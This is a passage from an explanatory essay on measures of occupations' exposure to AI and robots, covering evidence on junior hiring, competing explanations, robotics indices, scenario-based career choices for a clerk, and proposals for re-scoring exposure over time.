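| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
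| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (could be chance) |

Remote work explains much less here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young workers' jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires, identifying juniors mainly by job title. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues closely copied Lambert and Schindler's method, using age to define juniors, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the conflict comes from the data.

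Education is the more serious challenge to the ADP result, because adjusting for it halves the gap. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt new graduates' job prospects. But AI may reduce employment by replacing what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The decline also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which is hard to explain by graduates' problems alone.

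Relative employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the boom, which leaves about 17 to explain. The economist David Deming points out, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He argues that remote work had already split junior jobs into machine-readable pieces. If he is right, the effects of remote work and AI overlap, and no regression can fully separate them.

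### Whether recorded use predicts better than capability

Observed exposure tracks official job projections better than a capability score does, though the link is weak. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their observed exposure measure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024–34 and found that each additional 10 points of exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. At that rate, an occupation with the highest score, 75%, would be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with a score of zero. Eloundou's β, a capability score, showed no such link on its own.

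However, the projections are forecasts, so this agreement between two predictions doesn't test either against actual employment. Massenkoff and McCrory say that past official forecasts got the direction right but added little to a straight-line continuation of earlier trends. An occupation such as data entry, which older software was already shrinking, may have both a poor forecast and heavy use of Claude, even if AI has not yet eliminated any jobs there.

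Observed exposure, used as a single score, doesn't clearly predict employment better than β does. In ADP's data, ranking occupations by total Claude use gave nearly the same results for young workers as ranking them by β. Separating automated from complementary use improved the prediction. The BLS exposure categories don't make that distinction, and the agency says they aren't forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement. A career changer therefore can't conclude from a "very high" rating that an occupation is shrinking.

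### Whether AI takes the expert or the inexpert tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson's 2025 paper *Expertise* gives one reason equally exposed occupations can fare differently. Pay tends to rise when technology removes a job's easy tasks, although the occupation may employ fewer people, and tends to fall when technology removes the expert tasks.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the day entering receipts and the other half working out why accounts don't balance. If software takes over the receipts, only the hard cases remain, and some people who managed a few a day can't handle them all day long. Firms could then need fewer bookkeepers, but the ones they keep would be harder to replace and could ask for higher pay.

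Taxi driving illustrates the second possibility. Drivers used to study for a long time to learn the streets of a large city, but satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable. Millions of people can do the remaining task, driving safely, so more of them can enter the trade, and competition holds down drivers' earnings.

An index that scored half the tasks in both bookkeeping and taxi driving as exposed would rate the two occupations equally, though they are nearly opposites for a career changer. Bookkeeping jobs pay well but have become harder to get, while taxi jobs are easy to get but pay less. Bookkeeping could therefore be a good choice for someone with savings and time to train but a poor one for someone who needs work next month, and the reverse could be true of taxi driving.

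The theory is hard to see in current pay data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. They suggest that gains and losses may be cancelling out, or that employers are slow to change wages. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. A worker using the expertise argument to choose a job would have to look at the tasks themselves and ask which part takes longest to learn and whether AI can do it.

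### What fewer openings mean for a career changer

Someone changing occupation arrives as a new hire, so openings matter more to them than the number of people already employed. A small fall in employment can come with a large fall in openings. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, and employers replace the 20,000 who leave each year. If employers shrink the workforce by 5% without dismissing anyone, they hire 15,000 people that year, a quarter fewer. If workers also become nervous about moving and only 15,000 leave, employers hire 10,000, half the original number, for the same 5% fall in employment.

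The second case resembles recent US conditions, in which hiring and departures have both fallen across age groups and levels of exposure. A clerk who judges a possible new occupation by its total employment could therefore be far too optimistic about moving into it. The number of recent hires who had never done the job before would be more useful.

The finding that experienced workers are unaffected also may not apply to people who change occupations in middle age, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues group people by age, not by time in the occupation. A 45-year-old who has just become a claims clerk is in the same group as colleagues with 20 years in claims, who far outnumber the newcomers. If employers stopped hiring middle-aged newcomers, the group's total employment would hardly change at first.

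Newcomers to an occupation may face the same disadvantages as young workers, whatever their age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. A clerk who has just retrained has mostly codified knowledge of her new field, although her years of dealing with difficult customers may help. She would also need supervision and teaching, so she would be at a disadvantage under Lambert and Schindler's explanation too.

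The cause still matters for what she should do. If remote work is the problem, she can look for a job in the same occupation where people come in every day, and the problem may ease as firms learn to train people remotely. If AI is the problem, moving to a different workplace won't help for long.

The Danish study provides some evidence in the other direction. Since chatbots arrived, users have been more likely than non-users to switch occupation, especially into IT support and clerical jobs, which don't require formal credentials. Users who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations where chatbots were more relevant, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This shows that some people move successfully into more exposed occupations, but it doesn't prove that AI helped them, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots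 and to change jobs.

### What would show that AI is the cause

Better evidence would start with records of which firms use AI, when they started and what they use it for. Researchers can't get this from ADP's data because the firms are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead and found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that used Claude most heavily. But these states may differ from the others in many ways, including how many people work from home.

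With firm records, researchers could compare hiring of newcomers in four groups. The figures here are invented:

| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | −15% | −5% |
| Firms that didn't | −8% | −4% |

Hiring fell by 10 points more in exposed occupations than in others at adopting firms, and by 4 points more at non-adopting firms. The 6-point difference is the estimated effect of adoption, after removing anything that reduced hiring in all exposed occupations or in all jobs at adopting firms. Researchers would also need to compare firms with the same remote-work policies and check that hiring trends were similar across the groups before adoption.

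The estimate could still be too large if some firms bought AI because they had already decided to shrink. Adopters may also have caused some of the 4-point fall among non-adopters by taking their customers, which would make the estimate too small.

Random assignment could solve both problems. A software supplier that can't serve everyone at once could draw lots to decide which towns' employers get an AI system first. Researchers could track the hiring of newcomers at every employer in those towns, including those that turned the system down. If hiring of newcomers in exposed occupations fell faster in the chosen towns, AI would be the cause. Choosing towns instead of single firms would also capture the effect of customers moving between local rivals. This design would work better for dental practices and estate agents than for call centres, which compete nationally.

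## Do low-exposure jobs stay that way as AI broadens?

Even an index that predicted this year's hiring perfectly would not solve the clerk's harder problem, which is that she will spend ten to thirty years in her new occupation while AI keeps changing. Only one well-known exposure list is old enough to show what can happen to a low score over that much time.

### What became of the 2013 list

Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities were highest for low-paid routine and manual work, while indices built around language models rank better-paid office work highest. The 2013 probabilities are uncorrelated with Eloundou's 2023 scores, so an occupation in the safest quarter of the older list had roughly a one in four chance of being in the safest quarter of the newer one, the same as an occupation picked at random. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, also finds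 that indices from before language models are hardly related to later ones, and thinks this casts doubt on the whole research area.

Only the older list covers robots, so the comparison is not a clean test of one measure over time. But a worker in 2013 could not have known which technology would arrive first.

A worker who used that list to choose a new job would have looked for one that needed any of its nine bottleneck abilities, and the result would have depended on which ability they chose. A cashier who became a nurse, a job that needs caring and dexterity, would still be in one of the less exposed well-paid jobs by Steele and Cruz's average of five indices, while one who became a copywriter, a job that needs originality, would now do work that chatbots also do. Office clerks were exposed by both measures.

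The copywriter may not have lost much. Someone who was 25 in 2013 is 38 now, and in ADP's payroll data, employment of 35–49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has grown since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers many occupations, so employment in copywriting could have fallen. Even so, the copywriter had nine years of pay and experience before the technology arrived. Choosing a job from a list that is wrong about the technology can still be a decent decision if the worker gets established in time.

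The warnings about manual work may have been right but early. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than 450,000 paid rides a week. A taxi driver who retrained in 2013 did so more than a decade before the threat became serious. For someone planning a career, when a job becomes exposed matters about as much as whether it does.

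### Turning a snapshot into a sequence

Lund and colleagues object to the age of the 2023 scores, but they also write that even updated scores "will always be signals, not forecasts". O\*NET has dropped, added and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, and a fixed score can't include work that didn't exist when raters assigned it.

An old exposure score would still be useful for ranking occupations if AI improved equally at everything. The ranking becomes unreliable when some occupations catch up with others in exposure, so researchers need a way to estimate which ones will.

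The easiest way to check whether low-exposure jobs stay that way is to reuse existing exposure scores. Eloundou's α counts what a chatbot can do alone, and γ adds what extra software would make possible, so α can stand for an early scenario and γ for a later one. Suppose job X scores 0.10 on α and 0.70 on γ, while job Y scores 0.30 and 0.40. X looks safer today, but Y will be safer once firms have built the software. β is the average of α and γ, so it doesn't add a separate scenario.

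The method cannot represent AI exposure beyond γ. It treats any task that GPT-4 rated out of reach even with extra software as out of reach in every scenario, so dishwashers always score zero.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built the sequence deliberately. They describe five stages of AI:

1. Machine learning before ChatGPT.
2. Early language models.
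3. Models that also handle images and video.
4. Models that reason step by step.
5. Agents that carry out whole workflows with little supervision.

Language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each description and estimated what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could do at that stage. They had to reason through the parts of the task, give a number, and state their confidence. An occupation's score at each stage is the weighted average of its task estimates. The score for customer service representatives rises from about 50% at stage 2 to more than 80% at stage 4.

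Dominski and Lee then compared these changes with Current Population Survey data from the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Employment and hours had fallen more where exposure had risen more. Lund and colleagues report that 10 additional points of exposure were associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That is much larger than most estimates from payroll records, and the survey is not designed to represent single occupations, so the direction of the relationship is more credible than its size.

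The later stages are weaker evidence because GPT-4o was rating AI more capable than itself, using a prompt that described what that AI could do. A rater told that agents finish whole tasks unaided will give agents higher scores. The useful information is which occupations' scores rise most, but even that is a language model's guess until agents have tried the work.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* looks at how AI improves. Laboratories now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a score tells it how well it did. Tasks that are easy to practise in this way should fall to AI sooner. The index covers 17,951 tasks and gives zero to any that needs a body, which removes 43.9% of the tasks it scored. A language model rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether software can check the result, whether a computer can simulate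 the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The task's score is:

$$RL_i=\frac{\bar S_i-1}{9}\times 100$$

Here $\bar S_i$ is the average of the eight ratings. Suppose the task of checking a claim form against a policy is rated 9, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The average is 8.25 and the score is 81. If 90% of a claims clerk's work were like this and 10% were physical, she would score about 73.

Insurance claims and policy clerks actually score 70, among the ten highest. Data entry keyers are top with 76, and payroll clerks score 75. So the job nearest to the office clerk's, which is already exposed, also consists of work that AI can easily practise. Power plant operators and railway conductors score high on this index but low on the usual measure, language-model exposure, because their work involves little text but has clear right answers. Musicians and chief executives show the reverse. Someone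 who became a power plant operator because of the job's low language-model exposure might therefore have chosen badly.

Nobody has yet checked whether high-scoring tasks are the ones AI later learns to do. The gate for physical work also means this index, like γ, can't show a manual job becoming exposed.

Schaal tries to measure exposure without relying on current AI capabilities. The method starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as mathematics, is often easy for machines, while what people find effortless, such as handling objects, is hard for them. One explanation is that evolution had far longer to perfect the effortless skills. Schaal had language models score some 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors: how much people vary in how well they do the task, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is tacit, and how much better the brain's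 way of doing it is than a neural network's. By this measure, management, science and engineering are the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least.

Schaal hopes that such scores will stay stable as AI advances, but at most one of the four factors is fixed, namely how much people vary at a task, which doesn't depend on AI. Robot makers are now trying to collect training data, and better algorithms could narrow the gap with the brain. The index also has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's scores. Schaal treats this as validation, but it could equally mean that a language model asked about the theory gives much the same answer as one asked about GPT-4.

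### What robots would change

All these methods rank construction near the bottom for exposure, but Sartor, Seamans and Thompson rank it at the top in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026). They reduced 78 documents on robotics to 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over rough ground and working alongside people. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, 20 times per pair. They then weighted the abilities by their importance and level in each of 774 occupations, as Felten and his co-authors had done for AI.

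Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and logging equipment operators are among the most exposed, while university teachers and telemarketers are among the least. Across 22 broad job families, the ranking is almost the reverse of the Felten index for language models, with a correlation of −0.93. The scores below are averages for a few of those families, where 0 is the score of the average occupation.

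| Job family | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Community and social service | −1.04 | 0.89 |

The correlation describes job families, not single occupations, and care work is an important exception for career changers. Its exposure is close to average for robots and average or below for language models. A clerk who moves into construction swaps exposure to language models for exposure to robots, while one who moves into care avoids the extremes of both. But if robots became able to do most physical work, even a job with an average score would have a lot of exposure.

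Sartor and colleagues tell readers to treat the scores as a ranking and an upper bound, because they leave out cost, regulation and what robots can do now. The ranking is also flawed because an ability counts for more when many capabilities relate to it, so spatial orientation gets 11.75 out of 16 and finger dexterity only 4.51. Fewer capabilities involve fingers, but that doesn't mean finger work will be harder or easier for robots. This is partly why airline pilots are in the top 20.

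Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates whether existing robots can do each physical task. It finds that they can do about three-quarters of these tasks, which make up 34% of US working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed, while nurses and general repairers are not, because robots can do little of their work even in tightly controlled conditions. Over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots fell further behind in pay and employment, so this kind of score has a longer track record than any score for language models.

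Cost is the main thing holding robots back. They are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and Anthropic estimates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling as they have. That estimate assumes prices fall about 3% a year, according to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the index. The report adds that a job may be expensive to automate even when the robot itself is cheap. Robots can weld, for example, but using machines to move large parts, climb ladders and check the result as well would cost about five times as much as a person.

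The 40-year figure depends heavily on the 3% annual fall in robot prices. At that rate, robots would cost about 30% of today's price after 40 years. If prices fell by 10% a year, they would reach that level in under 12 years. A robot that worked twice as fast for the same price would cut the cost per task as much as 23 years of 3% price falls. Installation and programming also cost a lot relative to the robot. Sartor and colleagues expect robots that can adapt to new tasks without reprogramming to lower these costs.

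Robots' abilities have also spread slowly. According to Anthropic, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that pace, the 26% of physical work now beyond them would shrink only to 21% in ten years, and a clerk could treat nursing or dental work as fairly safe from robots for most of a career. That would change if the methods that worked for language models speed up robots in the same way, and no index can predict whether that will happen.

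### A stress test for the clerk's three moves

To test a move, the clerk needs its exposure in each scenario rather than a single score. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga supply the most practical way of getting there. They rate each piece of work from 0 to 4 on three separate scales: how much thinking it takes (*C*), how hard it is to do physically (*D*), and how far rules restrict the use of AI (*R*). Diagnosing a broken heating system takes judgment but no hands. Repairing it follows a procedure but means handling parts in an awkward space. An occupation's exposure in scenario *s* can then be written as:

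$$E_o(s)=\sum_i w_{oi}\;\mathbf{1}[C_i\le c_s]\;\mathbf{1}[D_i\le d_s]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i\le r_s]$$

The brackets equal 1 if AI in that scenario can clear the barrier. With limits that allow for contextual judgment, no physical work and no professional or legal restriction, the method puts 40.2% of US working time within reach of current AI. A researcher can then raise one limit and leave the others alone. Here is how an invented dental assistant's week might break down:

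| Work | Share of time | Obstacle | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up records and reminders | 15% | None | Language models |
| Chasing insurers for payment | 5% | Work across several systems | Software agents |
| Sterilising and laying out instruments | 25% | Handling objects at a fixed station | Agents with robots |
| Cleaning and restocking rooms | 15% | Handling objects in changing surroundings | Agents with robots |
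| Helping the dentist during treatment | 30% | Fast, delicate work on a patient | People only |
| Taking X-rays | 10% | The law requires a trained person | People only |

The assistant's exposure is therefore 0.15 with language models, 0.20 with software agents and 0.60 with robots as well. A community health worker starts higher, because forms, referrals and phone calls take up much of the day, but robots add little to that. These are invented scores for all three of the clerk's options:

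| Destination | Language models | Software agents | Agents with robots | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Community health worker | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Dental assistant | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Dental assisting is the best choice today, but community health work is the best choice in the worst case. The claims job is the easiest move, but it is the most exposed in every column, so it is a poor choice whatever she believes about the future.

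The last column shows the most she could regret each choice, meaning how much more exposed she would be than if she had picked the best job for the scenario that came true:

$$\text{regret}_d=\max_s\Big(E_d(s)-\min_k E_k(s)\Big)$$

By this rule, dental assisting is clearly the better choice. She would be 0.30 better off there than in community health work if robots don't come, and 0.05 worse off if they do, a gap smaller than the likely error in the scores. Two sensible definitions of a robust choice therefore lead to different jobs.

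If agents are certain and robots have a probability *q*, the expected exposure is 0.20 + 0.40*q* for the dental assistant and 0.50 + 0.05*q* for the community health worker. The community health worker therefore has the lower expected exposure only if *q* is above about 0.86. By the same calculation, over a career of 40 more years, community health work has the lower average exposure only if robots reach dental practices within about six years.

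An average across scenarios may still be the wrong basis for choosing a job. A clerk who could not recover from another job loss has good reason to pick the job that is best in the worst case, even if it is not the best in likelier ones. But many people in that position are older and may retire before capable robots arrive.

The clerk's current job changes too. If office work's exposure score rises from 0.55 today to 0.80 in the robot scenario, moving to dental assisting, at 0.60 in that scenario, is still a clear improvement. Comparing the future score for dental assisting with today's score for office work would make a good move look pointless.

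### Licences, liability and customers who want a person

Some jobs may keep their people even after AI can do the work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that, beyond the 40.2% of working time already within AI's reach, rules are a barrier for another 19.6%. Professional standards account for 11.5 points, statutes for 8.0, and work that needs a person to be morally answerable for only 0.1. They also cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every three months, whereas laws and professional rules take years or decades to change. A career changer with 15 years left to work could well retire before a rule changes.

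A rule that protects a task, however, may not protect the number of people who do it. Suppose the law reserves 30% of an occupation's hours for licensed staff and AI does the other 70% at almost no cost. One person could then do the work of three. Under the demand formula used for bookkeepers, with an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by 45% without anyone breaking the law. The licence may also belong to someone else. If a dental practice needs a licensed dentist but can use any equipment it likes, the licence protects the dentist but not the assistant. The clerk should therefore count a licence as protection only if the rule requires someone in her new job to do the work in person.

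Legal liability is harder to weigh because researchers have done little to measure how much work it protects. A clinic wants a qualified person to check doses in case one is wrong, and its insurer may require this. That is a reason to keep a checker, but one checker may oversee work that ten people used to do. If software came to make fewer mistakes than people, liability could also favor automation, because a clinic might be more likely to be sued for not using the software than for using it.

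Of the protections against automation, customers' preference for dealing with a person fits care work best. Anthropic lists preferences among the barriers to robots, and finds that much of the work that neither robots nor language models can do is highly interpersonal. But a preference delays automation only until the machine is cheap enough. Suppose patients would pay $10 more per visit for a human assistant, whose time costs $30, and a machine could do the same work for $15. The practice would save $15 per visit by switching and lose at most $10. Patients who are frightened or in pain might pay far more than $10 for a person. People whose insurance claims go through correctly probably wouldn't pay anything to know that a person handled them.

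These protections are worth most to the clerk where they don't depend on one another. A community health worker who visits people at home has their trust, and perhaps a funder's rule that a person must make the visit, while a claims clerk has little of either. Exposure scores leave out these protections, so two destination jobs with equal scores may differ greatly in how long they last.

### If AI can do nearly all work

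A stress test assumes that some occupations stay less exposed than others. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh dropped that assumption in a 2024 paper on scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, automation takes over tasks in order of increasing complexity. If there are always enough more complex tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and automation reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than new investment can put them to use.

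In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from accessory work, which isn't. The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some accessory work to people. Their pay settles at the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of human work could earn $20 elsewhere, that hour is worth about $20. Labour's share of national income then shrinks towards zero, though pay doesn't have to.

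In that world, every job would have an exposure score of nearly 1, so the score wouldn't help the clerk choose between them. By Restrepo's logic, occupations would still differ in how much computing it takes to reproduce their work. If Moravec's paradox holds, careful physical work might keep its value longer than paperwork, although the cost of robot hardware would matter too.

People disagree widely about how soon AI will be able to do a much broader range of work. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff know the technology better, but many of them write software, which AI already does well, so their answers may be a poor guide to work in dental practices. Forecasts for the whole economy also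 diverge quickly. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports Anthropic's scenarios for the United States, in which annual output in January 2030 is $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion with modest effects, $36.3 trillion with substantial effects and $44.4 trillion in the extreme case.

A worker who takes the extreme case seriously should care about how quickly a move pays for itself. If a dental assisting course costs the clerk $15,000 in fees and lost income and then raises her earnings by $9,000 a year, it pays off after 20 months of work. A four-year nursing degree might cost $120,000 and raise her earnings by $25,000 a year, so she would break even almost nine years from now. The degree would leave her better off than the course over a long career, but much worse off if pay collapses in 2033. In that case, wealth, public benefits and who owns the machines would matter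 far more to her than either qualification, and comparing occupations can't help with those.

### What repeated scoring would settle

Scoring the same tasks again every year would reduce much of this uncertainty about which low scores last. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls exposure scores measurements "whose validity decays rapidly" and argues for revalidating them periodically. Cost should not prevent this, since Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga can rerun their whole classification with three models for under $100.

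Changing the model that rates exposure can shift the scores even when the AI being rated stays the same, so researchers should also have the new rater score the old AI. This is easy with prompts like Dominski and Lee's, which describe the AI in question. Suppose an old model gave an occupation 0.35 for the AI of 2023, and a new model gives it 0.55 for the AI of 2026. If the new model gives it 0.45 for the AI of 2023, half of the apparent rise came from changing the rater.

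With a few years of such scores, a career adviser could look up how often occupations in the least exposed quarter are still in it five years later, and which kinds leave. That share would be a much better basis for advice than a single comparison between lists from 2013 and 2023, which covered different technologies.

Repeated scoring could also show which of the forward-looking indices to trust. Researchers would take 1,000 tasks that AI can't do today, record the 200 that each index rates most likely to be ones AI will be able to do next, and have AI attempt all 1,000 two years later. If AI could then do 200 of the tasks, a random selection of 200 would include about 40 that it could do. An index whose selection included 120 would be accurate enough to use in planning a career. AI has to attempt the tasks, and people who do the job have to check the results, because usage records would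 miss tasks that AI could do but employers haven't yet given it.
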